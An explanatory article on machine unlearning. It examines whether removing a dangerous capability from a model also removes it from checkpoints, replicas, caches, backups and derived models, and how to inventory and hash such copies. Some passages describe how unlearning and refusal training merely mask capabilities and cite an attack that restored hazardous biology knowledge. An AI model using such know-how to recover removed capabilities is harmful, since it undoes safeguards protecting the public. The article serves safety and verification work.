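# Whether unlearning removes a capability from a model's backups and replicas

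## What unlearning changes and what counts as a copy

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for making a trained AI model lose something it learned. This may be the influence of particular training data or a capability, meaning something the model can do, whether or not it normally does it. Developers use unlearning when a person asks them to delete personal data, when a licence bars the use of a text, or when a model turns out to have dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge of pathogens. They edit the finished model because retraining a large model from scratch without the offending material usually costs too much.

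Unlearning produces a new set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and leaves every other set unchanged. A copy saved before the edit keeps the full capability until someone replaces it, deletes it or locks it away. This follows from how researchers define unlearning. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) defines it as a function that takes a trained model and outputs a new one. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) define it in much the same way in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work on large language models.

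*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, who envisioned systems "capable of forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". This idea is broader than unlearning defined as a function from one model to another, because a system can include backups and standby machines, which such a function does not change.

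### Weights and checkpoints

Training adjusts a model's weights, usually billions of numbers, until its outputs fit the training data. Those numbers hold what the model has learned. In a report on protecting weights from theft, the research organization RAND (2024) named only two other things that someone with a stolen file would need. These were computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and said a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. A company's own engineers already have the code and the machines, so they can run a copied weights file as a complete model.

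A large model can run on modest hardware if speed does not matter. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) describes running Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (learned numbers), on a single Apple M5 Max with 128 GB of memory. The weights do not fit in that memory, so the software reads most of them from a solid-state drive as it needs them. Each token took 4.14 seconds at first and 1.87 seconds after a software change. At the faster speed, a thousand-token answer takes about half an hour, which is too slow for a commercial service but not much of an obstacle for someone who wants one dangerous answer.

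A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. *Orbax* (Gaffney, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's software for writing checkpoints. A training run saves them periodically so that it can resume from the latest one after a hardware failure. Besides the weights, a checkpoint can hold the state of the optimizer (the procedure that calculates each change to the weights) and the run's position in the training data. Gaffney and colleagues note that someone who only wants to run the model can discard both of these. A checkpoint that an engineer saved only so that training could resume is therefore also a usable model, with whatever capabilities it had at that point. A checkpoint from early in training may predate the capability that unlearning is meant to remove.

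### How large a copy is

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. The common 16-bit formats use 2 bytes, so for a model with 400 billion parameters:

400 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 bytes = 800 × 10⁹ bytes = 800 GB

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to a coarser value. A model with 400 billion parameters takes 400 GB at 8 bits and 200 GB at 4 bits. Meta reduced its 405-billion-parameter Llama model from 16 bits to 8, which let it run within a single server node, according to a 2024 company announcement quoted on the developer Simon Willison's weblog.

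Many current models mix number formats, which makes the simple calculation misleading. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model in the example, but Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashBoot*, give its checkpoint size as 805 GB, or about half a byte per parameter. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) implies a size of about 893 GB for the same model and lists Kimi K3 at roughly 1,560 GB.

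Data centres routinely copy files of this size. A 10-gigabit-per-second network link can carry 800 GB in under eleven minutes. When Gaffney and colleagues saved the 405-billion-parameter Llama from 64 graphics processors to cloud storage, the median background save took 173 seconds, and loading it back took 117 seconds. Within one rack of servers, Zhu and colleagues copied DeepSeek-V4-Pro from a running server to others in about 0.32 seconds, compared with 87 seconds using existing software.

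RAND considers the size of frontier weights, which reaches terabytes, helpful to defenders because it makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. That is reasonable for theft, but size helps much less with the authorized copies that a company's own systems make every day.

### The copies that operators keep

A replica is one of several identical copies of a model that serve users or stand ready to. Each copy can answer a limited number of requests at once, so operators add replicas when demand rises. They also replace replicas that fail. Zhu and colleagues note that a service loads its weights when it is first deployed, when it restarts after an idle period, when load rises, and when it recovers from a fault. Each time, the new replica gets whatever version of the weights its source holds. In *FlashBoot* the source can be a replica that is already running, so one replica that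 has not undergone unlearning can become nine in under a second.

Cached weights are a copy kept on or near the serving machine so that the model loads faster. *Toward Collective Model Intelligence* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the main files sit in cloud object storage and a shared cache holds recently used or preloaded files in memory or on solid-state drives. The cache is meant to reduce traffic, since 20 instances that each read a complete 40 GB model transfer about 800 GB in total. However, it adds copies that also have to be updated when the main file changes.

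A standby system is a second installation, often at another site, that holds the model ready to take over if the main one fails. It is easy to overlook because it normally serves no users. A backup is a copy for restoring a system after loss or damage. A working backup preserves the system's earlier state, including the capability that unlearning was meant to remove.

A derived model is one that a developer makes from another model, to suit a particular task or cut running costs. The developer may fine-tune the original (train it further on narrower data), merge its weights with another model's, compress it, or distil it by training a second model on its outputs. Meta's 8-bit Llama is a derived model, and unlearning on the 16-bit original would leave the 8-bit file unchanged. Distilled models are harder to trace because they may have picked up the capability without sharing any weights with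 the original. In the same 2024 announcement, Meta changed its licence to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models, so some derived models may belong to people Meta has never dealt with.

### Two separate questions

To find out whether a capability is gone, someone has to check whether the weights that unlearning produced still have it and whether any untreated copies of the model remain.

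Suppose a company finds that its model can write working attack code for a type of industrial controller. It applies unlearning, the capability vanishes from the treated version, and engineers load that version onto all six replicas. A month later a storage fault wipes the replicas, the engineers restore last quarter's backup, and the service can write attack code again. Suppose instead that the company destroys every older copy of the model, including the backup, but the unlearning had only stopped the model from showing the capability. A customer fine-tunes the treated version on harmless text, and it can write attack code again even though no older copy exists.

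Evidence about model versions that have undergone unlearning is discouraging so far. Shankar and colleagues grade unlearning by depth. The shallowest stops the model from producing the unwanted output under ordinary prompts. Deeper unlearning weakens the model's internal representation of the material, and the deepest makes the model equivalent to one that never trained on it. None of the families of methods they surveyed achieved that equivalence. They cite one attack that intervened in an unlearned model's internal activity without changing any weights. It raised the model's score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

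Results like that affect how useful it is to search for old copies. If the capability is easy to recover from the treated version, a skilled attacker who holds its weights gains little from also finding a backup. Removing the old copies still guards against a more ordinary failure, in which a restart or a restore returns the capability to every user without any attack.

### Removing data and removing a capability

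Researchers use "unlearning" for two aims. For privacy, they try to remove the influence of chosen training examples, so that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. For safety, they try to remove a capability, whichever examples it came from. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), unlearning was used first for privacy and copyright, and later against hazardous capabilities. Much of the evidence is still about removing data.

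Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between removing data and removing a capability with a model that has learned to recognize shapes. The examples to remove are two circles and a star. The training data contain several other circles but few other stars. Retraining the model without those three examples removes the data completely. The retrained model no longer recognizes the star, but it still recognizes the circles because it learned about circles from the remaining examples. If a model never memorized the chosen examples, the correct way to remove their influence can be to leave the model unchanged.

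If the circles are replaced with documents about a pathogen, the same problem becomes a safety problem, and tests designed for privacy can miss it. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a membership inference test, which tries to tell whether a given text was in the training data, may find no trace of the chosen documents in a model that retains knowledge of the subject. They also cite experiments in which data removal methods failed badly when researchers had identified only part of the corrupted training data. A developer who wants to remove a dangerous capability is usually in that position, with some examples of the capability but no complete list of the training data that produced it.

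Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, imagine a model that trained without permission on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems. If it stops answering those problems, the removal looks successful. But the solutions may also have made it better at mathematics in general, and the data still influences the model as long as that improvement remains.

Both groups want separate words for removing data and removing capabilities, but they disagree about which to call "unlearning". Triantafillou and colleagues would keep the term for capabilities and call the removal of data "untraining", whereas Yoon and colleagues would reserve "unlearning" for data. Until usage settles, readers cannot tell from the word alone which of the two an author tried to remove.

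Good results in unlearning data do not easily carry over to removing capabilities. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) consider the limits of unlearning particularly severe for controlling capabilities, partly because a model may rebuild a lost capability by recombining harmless knowledge that it kept. A method that deletes one person's records well may do little against a skill that draws on much of chemistry. Copies pose the same problem for both aims, since a backup made before unlearning retains the influence of a person's data as well as the skill.

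### Refusal training and output filters

Companies more often limit what a model does with methods that leave the capability in the weights. One is refusal training, which further trains the model to decline certain requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) contrasts unlearning with such safety training, which teaches the model to use capabilities selectively, depending partly on how legitimate and harmless a request seems, rather than removing them entirely. This is often intended, because a model needs information about doses to help a nurse check one, even if it should refuse to help a poisoner.

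An output filter is separate software that checks the model's text and blocks some of it before the user sees it. Yoon and colleagues group filters with other measures that act only while the model is running and leave its weights unchanged.

Refusal training changes a model's weights but leaves the capability in place, so every later copy of the weights file contains both the refusals and the capability. Copies made before the training have the capability without the refusals. A filter is separate from the weights file, so a standby system that starts without it serves the model unfiltered.

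Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, but in practice many methods only mask it, as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* acknowledges. Shankar and colleagues interpret the attacks to date as showing that existing unlearning methods are not meaningfully more robust than safety training, because both mostly obscure what the model knows.

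## Deciding what the claim of removal covers

A company that says it has removed a capability may mean from the model its customers now use, from every file it stores, or from everything that it and its partners hold. To support a claim about the model customers use, engineers test one version and confirm that every replica runs it. For stored files, they must also search checkpoints, caches, standby systems and backups. For partners' copies, they rely on other people to search. A company that has checked only the model customers use can easily make a claim that listeners take to cover its backups too.

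Researchers' formal definitions of removal differ in the same way. Nearly all concern deleted training records rather than capabilities, but they show which copies a claim leaves out.

### The usual definition compares two models

The standard definition, (ε, δ)-unlearning, requires the treated version to be hard to tell apart from a model that never trained on the deleted records. Because training involves chance, such as the random order of examples, the definition compares the probabilities of producing particular models.

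Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, give the version that Sekhari and colleagues proposed in 2021. S is the training data and U is the part to delete, so S ∖ U is what remains. A is the training algorithm and Ā the unlearning algorithm. T(S) is any extra information that the developer saved to help with unlearning. For every set F of possible models:

Pr[Ā(U, A(S), T(S)) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Ā(∅, A(S ∖ U), T(S ∖ U)) ∈ F] + δ

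The same must hold with the two probabilities swapped. On the left, the developer trains on everything and then deletes U. On the right, the developer never had U and runs the unlearning algorithm with an empty request, written ∅.

The values of ε and δ set how far the two cases may differ. If both are zero, the probabilities are identical. If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so an outcome with a 10% chance without U may have a chance of up to about 16.5% plus δ after unlearning.

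T(S) is an input to the unlearning algorithm, but the definition compares only the output models. According to *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (2023), T(S) can be the entire dataset. A developer could therefore keep all the original data, including U, and still satisfy the definition. Lu and colleagues point out that the definition places no requirement on information stored outside the unlearned model.

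*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) credits Ginart and colleagues with proposing, in 2019, a guarantee against attackers who know the algorithm's internal state. In *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi separated guarantees about the published model from guarantees about everything the algorithm saves, and called the second kind "perfect" unlearning. Their basic method takes a few more training steps on the remaining data, adds random noise to the weights and publishes the noisy model. Developers have a practical reason to secretly keep the noise-free weights, because starting the next deletion from them keeps the work per deletion constant. Without those weights, the work per deletion grows with the logarithm of the number of deletions, and for some kinds of model the method gave no useful perfect version.

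Those hidden weights can also leak. Chourasia and Shah (2022) proved in *Forget Unlearning* that an algorithm can satisfy the definition at every release and still reveal a deleted record. The algorithm keeps hidden information about the record and puts a little of it into each new model, so someone who observes enough releases can identify the record. They constructed this algorithm for the proof and did not find it in a real product. But it means that passing the test at every release does not show that the developer's private storage is harmless. Chourasia and Shah would require deletion algorithms to keep no hidden state that deleted records may have influenced.

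### Definitions that cover storage and sharing

Lu and colleagues propose "system-aware" unlearning, which compares everything the system has saved. They write I(S, U) for what remains in storage after the system has trained on S and deleted U. This includes the model and any stored examples, intermediate models and statistics. For every S there must be a subset S′, chosen without knowing which records people will ask to delete, such that for every U and every set F of possible stored states:

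Pr[I(S, U) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε · Pr[I(S′ ∖ U, ∅) ∈ F] + δ

Again, the inequality must hold in both directions.

The subset S′ makes the system-aware definition more lenient in one respect. Suppose a system picks 1,000 training examples at random, trains on them and discards the rest. When someone asks it to delete ten of the 1,000, it retrains on the other 990. This fails the usual definition, because a fresh run would have picked a full 1,000 from the remaining data, but it meets the system-aware definition because nothing in storage reveals the ten, so a system that stores less has less to remove. Lu and colleagues developed algorithms for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, but not for large language models.

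Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, go further and include what the company has told other people. They compare two worlds. In the real world, a person gives data to a company and later asks the company to delete it. In the ideal world, that person never contacts the company. The company's memory and everyone else's view of it should look almost the same in both:

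| Pr[D(memory, outsiders' view) = 1 in the real world] − Pr[D(memory, outsiders' view) = 1 in the ideal world] | ≤ ε(λ)

D is any test for telling the two worlds apart. The error ε(λ), which is separate from the ε above, must shrink very quickly as the security parameter λ (such as the length of a secret key) increases.

Under this strict standard, a database that marks a record "deleted" but leaves it on the disk fails. So does a company that has passed the data to anyone else, because it can no longer make sure that the data disappears. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker, conditional version for companies that rent storage from a larger provider. The company must forward deletion requests, and the guarantee holds as long as the provider carries them out. They also observe that a company cannot delete data if it does not know where the data is.

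Garg and colleagues show that a company can train a model and still come close to their standard. In their example, the company stores its training data in a structure that keeps no trace of past entries. It has only one model, which it replaces with the output of a deletion algorithm at each deletion request, so it has no older versions.

### One old checkpoint

Suppose a developer retrains a model from scratch without U, the most thorough removal available, but leaves one checkpoint from the original training run on a disk. Suppose also that 99% of training runs with U produce a checkpoint that can recite a certain passage from U, compared with 0.1% of runs without U.

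The retrained model satisfies the usual definition with ε and δ both zero. The checkpoint does not affect this result, because it does not appear in the inequality.

Under the system-aware definition, F can be the set of stored states that contain a checkpoint able to recite the passage. The left side of the inequality is then 0.99. With ε at 0.5, the right side is δ plus 1.65 × 0.001, or about δ + 0.002. The inequality holds only if δ is at least 0.988, which would be almost no guarantee. The checkpoint also fails Garg and colleagues' test, since D can prompt it for the passage.

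A checkpoint that predates U, however, passes under all of these definitions.

The checkpoint's location also matters. Lu and colleagues define the stored state as what the algorithm saves, so a nightly copy made by a separate storage team counts as stored state only if whoever applies the definition includes that team's systems.

| Where the old checkpoint remains | (ε, δ)-unlearning | System-aware unlearning | Garg and colleagues' definition |
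|---|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Can hold | Fails | Fails |
| Company backup outside the training system | Can hold | Depends on where the system ends | Fails |
| A partner's server only | Can hold | Can hold | Fails |

Under Garg and colleagues' conditional version, however, a company that forwarded the deletion request has met its obligation for the partner's copy, even if the partner ignored the request. That is a fair way to assign blame, but the partner can still run the checkpoint.

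### Assuming that old copies are gone

Some current research assumes that no old copies exist. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (October 2026) studied an owner who receives one deletion request after another and responds to each by running a few noisy training steps on the remaining data. The new model is then certified as hard to distinguish from the one the same process would have produced if the deleted group had never been in the data.

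Benarroch and colleagues assume that between requests the owner keeps only the current model, the remaining data and public facts such as the size of each request. They rule out cached gradients (saved calculations from training) and checkpoints that involve deleted records. They also assume the owner withdraws each old release when publishing a new one, so nobody can query or obtain the old one.

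Their experiment used a simple classifier of handwritten digits, trained on images from 2,480 writers. After 100 requests, each deleting one writer's images, the version with 51 training steps per request averaged 87.4% accuracy, compared with 88.4% before any deletion. A laboratory can easily keep only one copy of such a small model, but a commercial language model has the caches, standby systems and backups described earlier.

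The certificates remain valid through later updates because each update depends only on the current model, the remaining data and public facts. If two starting models are hard to tell apart, they remain so after the same update. This argument fails if a later update uses an old checkpoint, or if engineers restore one and continue from it. The deleted data can then re-enter the model, and earlier certificates no longer cover the new release. An unused checkpoint does not affect later releases, but anyone who opens the file gets the old model. If an old release stays available, an attacker may also be able to reconstruct deleted data by comparing the old and new releases.

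Benarroch and colleagues measured what happens when a different assumption fails, that deletion requests are independent. They planted an artificial user with 16 copies of one mislabelled image, then tested whether an attacker could tell that this user had been in the training data. When the owner deleted the user in a single request, the measured leakage was 0.15, below the 0.30 that the certificate allowed. When the owner split the same user across eight requests and certified each one separately, leakage rose to 0.91. This is a worst case, since a real writer showed little leakage either way, but it shows that separately certified deletions can together produce a result that no certificate covers.

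In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (April 2026) assume an "instant overwrite principle", under which the original model goes offline as soon as the unlearned one replaces it. They say that compliance considerations typically require this, but cite no source. Their results do not depend on the assumption, because it makes their task harder. Their attacks have to infer from the unlearned model alone which category of data the developer removed.

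Readers go wrong if they take the principle as a description of how companies operate. If the original model survives in a backup or on a standby machine, attacks that need both the original and the unlearned model become possible again, including one that Zheng and colleagues set aside as unrealistic. An attacker who wants a dangerous capability does not need to compare the two and can run the original.

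### A capability has no list of records

The definitions by Lu, Garg, Benarroch and their colleagues all start from U, the particular data that someone wants deleted. If a person asks a company to delete their data, U is that person's records. A developer who wants to remove a capability rarely has a complete list of the data that produced it to use as U.

Even if U contains every document about attacks on industrial controllers, a model retrained without U might recombine harmless knowledge into the same capability, as Barez and colleagues describe. Unlearning could then fully meet the usual definition and still leave the capability in place.

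A model can also fail the usual definition of unlearning even though the capability is gone. Chourasia and Shah describe a deliberately useless algorithm that answers every deletion request with the same untrained model. That model contains nothing about the deleted records and has no capabilities, yet it fails the definition because it is nothing like a retrained model. Meeting the definition is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a capability to be gone.

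What does carry over is the question of which copies to count. A claim about a capability can set a limit on test scores in place of a comparison with retraining. For every set of weights w in the places that the claim covers:

highest score that any of the agreed attacks gets from w ≤ τ

Here τ (tau) might be the score that people achieve without the model. The result depends on which attacks the testers tried, so the claim has to list them.

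Some rules for deleting personal data do not suit removing capabilities. Garg and colleagues let a company keep results it computed with differential privacy, which adds noise so that any one record barely affects the result. A model trained this way can still learn what thousands of records have in common, and a capability is usually that kind of knowledge.

Garg and colleagues' main definition also requires the company's memory to look as if the data had never arrived, so the company can't keep even a record that it deleted something. Someone removing a dangerous capability needs such a record, because a list of the files they destroyed, with content hashes, is some of the best evidence they have. Garg and colleagues mention a possible variant that would let the company remember that a deletion took place, but not what the data was.

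Under system-aware unlearning, stored training examples count as well. A company that destroys every old copy of the model but keeps the documents the model learned the skill from may be able to train the skill back into the treated version. If a claim of removal covers only the weights, the company should state that limit.

### Three claims and the evidence for each

The company whose model could write attack code for industrial controllers might make any of the following claims.

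The company might claim, "Every replica that serves customers runs version 7.2, which solved none of our 200 controller tasks under the attacks in our test report." To support this, it needs to show that the content hash of the weights on each of its six replicas matches that of the file it tested. If the service runs a quantized version, the testers must have used that version. If customers can fine-tune the model, the attacks should include further training. The claim covers only the replicas that serve customers, so it can be true even if last quarter's backup can still produce working attack code.

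A company might claim, "As of 1 June, no weights on any system we operate solve these tasks under those attacks, except one encrypted backup that we will delete on 1 September." This claim needs an inventory drawn from the storage systems, because engineers forget copies. For each old file, the inventory should record whether someone replaced, deleted or locked it, and when. Derived models need their own tests. The claim has to mention the encrypted backup because locking a file does not remove the model's capability. The company should also be able to show who holds the key. The claim needs a date because restoring a single old copy could make it false.

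A broader claim is "Neither we nor anyone we supplied with weights still holds a version that solves these tasks under those attacks." To support it, the company also needs a complete list of transfers, including those to cloud providers and contractors. Each recipient has to provide an equally detailed inventory, covering any models it derived and anyone it passed the weights to. Even then, the company relies partly on the recipients' word. Garg and colleagues note that proving deletion is impossible in general, because a dishonest holder can always make a secret copy. If the company ever published the weights, it cannot list everyone who has them and can at most support the claim about its own systems.

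## Finding every copy

A company that claims to have no untreated weights left on its systems needs a list of where they could be. Engineers can compile one by following the model from training into service, because almost every step leaves copies. The table shows the usual arrangements, though a company's settings may differ.

| Copy | Has the capability? | How long it lasts | What normally replaces it |
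|---|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint in memory | Yes, if training had got that far | Until a full checkpoint reaches permanent storage | A newer checkpoint |
| Training checkpoint in permanent storage | Late ones do, early ones may not | Until someone deletes it | Nothing |
| Release file in the model registry | Yes | Until someone overwrites or deletes it | The next release, unless the registry keeps both |
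| Replica in accelerator memory | Yes | Until the process stops | The next deployment |
| Cached weights on a local disk | Yes | As long as the deployment or cache entry | The next deployment, if it clears the old entry |
| Container image with weights inside | Yes | Until clean-up, both in the image store and on each machine | A new image, though old ones often remain |
| Standby region | Yes | Until the next synchronization | A copy of the new release |
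| Backup | Yes | Its retention period | A newer backup |
| Old version in versioned storage | Yes | Until a person or a rule deletes that version | Nothing |
| Evaluation or research copy | Yes | Until its user deletes it | Nothing |
| Derived model | Usually, but it needs its own test | As long as someone uses it | A new model made from the treated version |

### Copies made during training

Large training runs fail often. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 54-day period of Meta's Llama 3 training with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. Operators therefore save their progress frequently and in several places. The system described in the paper keeps recent changes in the memory of the training machine and a neighbouring machine, and from time to time writes a full checkpoint to remote storage. Once that checkpoint is safely stored, the system clears the older copies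 from memory, but the remote checkpoint remains.

The frequent saves record only what has changed since the last full checkpoint, so they aren't enough to run the model. Combined with that checkpoint, they reproduce a later state of the model. An engineer who finds a full checkpoint from before the capability appeared should therefore check whether later changes are stored alongside it.

A checkpoint for resuming training is much larger than a release file. In the common setup that Han and colleagues describe, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight and another 12 for a more precise 32-bit copy of it and two running averages that the optimizer uses. For 400 billion parameters:

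400 × 10⁹ parameters × 14 bytes = 5.6 × 10¹² bytes = 5.6 TB

*BitSnap* (2025) gives a similar figure of 2.3 TB for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, or about 13 bytes each. Most of that space holds optimizer data, which isn't needed to run the model.

Old checkpoints also tend to stay around. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) describes a production training platform on which evaluation jobs download each new checkpoint soon after it appears. Once demand falls, the platform moves the files from solid-state drives to cheaper hard disks without changing their path names. It does not delete them, because "all checkpoint files must be preserved for traceability". The evaluation jobs' downloads are additional copies, which the training team may not have recorded.

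Some developers publish their checkpoints. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), OLMo-3-7B has one for about every 4 billion tokens of training, and Apertus-8B has one for about every 210 billion. OLMo-3-7B was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which makes about 1,500 checkpoints, and Apertus-8B on roughly 15 trillion, which makes about 70.

### Early checkpoints may lack the capability

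A model can gain much of its skill late in training. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web research, tested checkpoints from different stages after briefly fine-tuning each on the same examples. Between the end of general pre-training and the end of the next stage, scores rose from 35.83% to 74.12% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 43.29% to 73.78% on HumanEval+, a programming test. The final checkpoint had three passes through the fine-tuning examples, compared with the others' two, so the extra pass may explain part of the gain.

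A company could sort its own checkpoints the same way, with a test of the dangerous capability. The brief fine-tuning matters because a raw checkpoint may not follow instructions well enough to show what it can do. Testers should try every checkpoint, since some ZGCM-1 scores dropped from one checkpoint to the next. A low score is only limited evidence that a checkpoint is safe. The earlier ZGCM-1 checkpoint still solved over a third of the mathematics problems, and someone with the right data could train an early checkpoint further.

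Training records can help when someone can name the data to remove. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, recorded which examples went into each step of a training run. To remove chosen examples, the software returned to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and repeated the rest of the training without them. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) also uses checkpoints from before the unwanted data, so a company may have a good reason to keep some of these checkpoints. The records cannot replace testing for a capability, because a capability comes with no such list of examples.

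### Copies made for serving

A finished model usually goes into a model registry, a catalogue from which deployment software takes approved versions. Each replica loads the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the processors that run large models. NVIDIA's *Model Caching* describes software that lets a new replica copy the weights directly from the memory of a running one. With such software, replacing the registry file is not enough, because an old replica can keep supplying the old weights to new ones.

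KServe, an open-source serving system, can cache a model on the local disks of chosen machines. It reports how many copies exist and which machines have them, which gives engineers part of their inventory. However, the program that monitors each machine checks only one configured folder. If the weights are elsewhere on the disk, it misses them and keeps starting new downloads.

*Model weights caching and image caching*, a guide to an AWS model-serving product, describes a separate cache folder for each deployment, so a machine that runs two deployments of one model has two copies of the weights. When an operator deletes a deployment, the software removes its cached weights from the machines. When a machine fails, its replacement gets a fresh copy from main storage, but someone still has to account for the failed machine's drive.

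NVIDIA's *Helm Model Caching* describes a system in which several jobs can share a cache. The first job downloads the weights, and later jobs that need the same files connect to that copy. Each set of files has its own identifier, so a treated version should get a new identifier and a new cache, leaving the old cache in place. NVIDIA gives commands for listing these caches but no expiry time.

Container images, which package software to run the same way on any machine, are easy to miss. Most contain only the serving program and the weights arrive separately, but some teams build the weights into the image. KServe explained when it announced version 0.14 of its software that the cluster (the group of machines running the service) manages the caching of such images. A search for weights files would miss these weights unless it also looked inside the images.

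A standby region is up to date only if its copying process follows the registry. If engineers copied the weights there by hand, the old version stays until they copy the new one. Research copies are harder to find, because a researcher can download the model to a workstation without using the deployment systems.

### Caches that cannot run the model

Serving software also caches data other than weights. As a model processes text, it calculates intermediate values called attention state, which the server keeps so the model does not have to process the same text again. A prompt cache keeps these values for text that many requests share, such as a long set of instructions. An answer cache keeps finished responses and returns them when someone repeats a question.

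Nobody can run the model from these caches, so they do not count as copies of it. But if the old model once wrote attack code for an industrial controller, an answer cache may keep returning that code after every replica has moved to the treated version. Stored attention state also comes from the old weights and does not fit the new ones. Engineers should clear all three kinds of cache when they change versions.

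### When the removal is an adapter

A developer may distribute unlearning as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that software adds to the model as it loads. In a common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter changes a table of weights W as follows:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains about 268 million numbers. An adapter made of a 16,384 × 16 table B and a 16 × 16,384 table A contains 2 × 16,384 × 16 = 524,288 numbers, or about 0.2% as many. At that ratio, an adapter for an 800 GB model takes about 1.6 GB, which is easy to send to every server.

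The base file does not change, though, so every copy of it is still untreated, and a server that starts without the adapter runs the original model. The same is true of in-context unlearning, which, as X notes, changes the text supplied to the model and leaves its weights fixed.

The company can instead calculate W′ once, save it as a new full-size file and replace the base files with it, as in any other update. It should then treat the adapter as sensitive too, because anyone who has both W′ and BA can work out W, apart from rounding.

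### An example with 89 stored copies

A hypothetical company serves an 800 GB model from 60 serving groups, each a set of machines that together run one replica. Each group has a copy of the model on disk. Real weights are usually split into many files, but the table counts each complete copy as one file.

| Stored files | Number | Does an ordinary update replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Disk copies at the serving groups | 60 | Yes |
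| Registry copies | 2 | Yes |
| Standby copy | 1 | Yes |
| Training checkpoints | 12 | No |
| Weekly full backups | 13 | No |
| Four-bit version | 1 | No |
| Total | 89 | 63 yes, 26 no |

The four-bit version takes 200 GB and needs its own treatment. If the checkpoints contain only weights, the 89 files take up 88 × 800 GB + 200 GB = 70.6 TB.

After the update, every customer uses the treated version, and 26 untreated copies remain. If new backups contain the treated version, the old ones disappear one a week and are all gone after 13 weeks. The checkpoints and the four-bit version stay until someone deletes or treats them. If tests show that the first four checkpoints lack the capability, 22 of the 26 files still have it. If the company had sent out an adapter instead, all 89 files would still be untreated.

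Versioned storage can increase the number of copies. Amazon S3, a widely used storage service, offers versioning, which is off by default. AWS explains that once a customer turns it on, overwriting a file keeps the old version, and deleting a file only places a marker on top of it. Users can restore the earlier version in both cases. Each version is a complete file rather than a record of changes, according to *managing storage*, a third-party copy of AWS guidance. An old version of an 800 GB model file therefore takes up another 800 GB and can be used to run the model.

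Suppose the invented company keeps its registry and its training checkpoints in versioned storage. The update keeps the old versions of the two registry files, so 28 untreated copies remain instead of 26. Engineers then delete the 12 checkpoints in the usual way. An ordinary file listing shows only 14 untreated copies (the 13 backups and the four-bit version), but the other 14 are still in storage. AWS points out that engineers have to request a list of versions to see them. To remove them permanently, the engineers must name each version in the delete request or, as AWS suggests, set a rule that deletes old versions automatically.

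### Hashes and signatures

The inventory should list every file with its location, owner and content hash. Engineers can then compare each hash with those of the treated and untreated versions. Reading the files to hash them takes little time even for large models. *ByteCheckpoint* reports reading single files at 2 to 3 GB per second on its platform. At 2.5 GB per second, reading all 70.6 TB in the example one file at a time would take about eight hours.

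*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to record the hashes. One list covers every file in a model, including weights and configuration, and a digital signature protects the list. Anyone with a copy of the model can check whether it exactly matches what the publisher signed. NVIDIA uses this format to sign each version of its models. A company removing a capability could keep signed lists for the model before and after unlearning, and use the earlier list to search for old copies.

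A matching hash is strong evidence that two files are identical, but copies of the same model can have different hashes. The hash changes if someone saves the weights in another format, compresses them or splits them into a different number of pieces. Training checkpoints are a common example. Each processor saves its own part of the model, as Han and colleagues explain, so none of the pieces will match the release file.

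A four-bit version contains different numbers and always has a different hash. In a 2026 Internet-Draft, an individual proposal that is not an adopted standard, Sharif suggests signing both full-precision and quantized weights. That would help with compressed versions the company knows about, but a version that an engineer made without telling anyone would still be missing from the list.

### Tracing where models came from

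A lineage record shows which model came from which. Whenever someone fine-tunes, merges, distils or compresses a model, they should record the hashes of the old and new weights, the method, the date and where the result went. Engineers can then start from the untreated version and list everything made from it. A signature alone does not provide this information. In 2025 Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add details such as training data sources and model versions to their signing format.

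Public records of which models were derived from which are poor. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, name no parent. The site neither requires developers to name a parent nor checks what they enter.

Storage scans can find files that nobody recorded by searching disks and cloud storage for large files and examining their format. Bin Adil and Aamir note that files in safetensors, a common format for weights, begin with a short list of the name, type and shape of each table of weights. A scanner can compare that list with the model's structure after reading only a few kilobytes. It cannot read encrypted backups without the key, and it will miss machines that are switched off.

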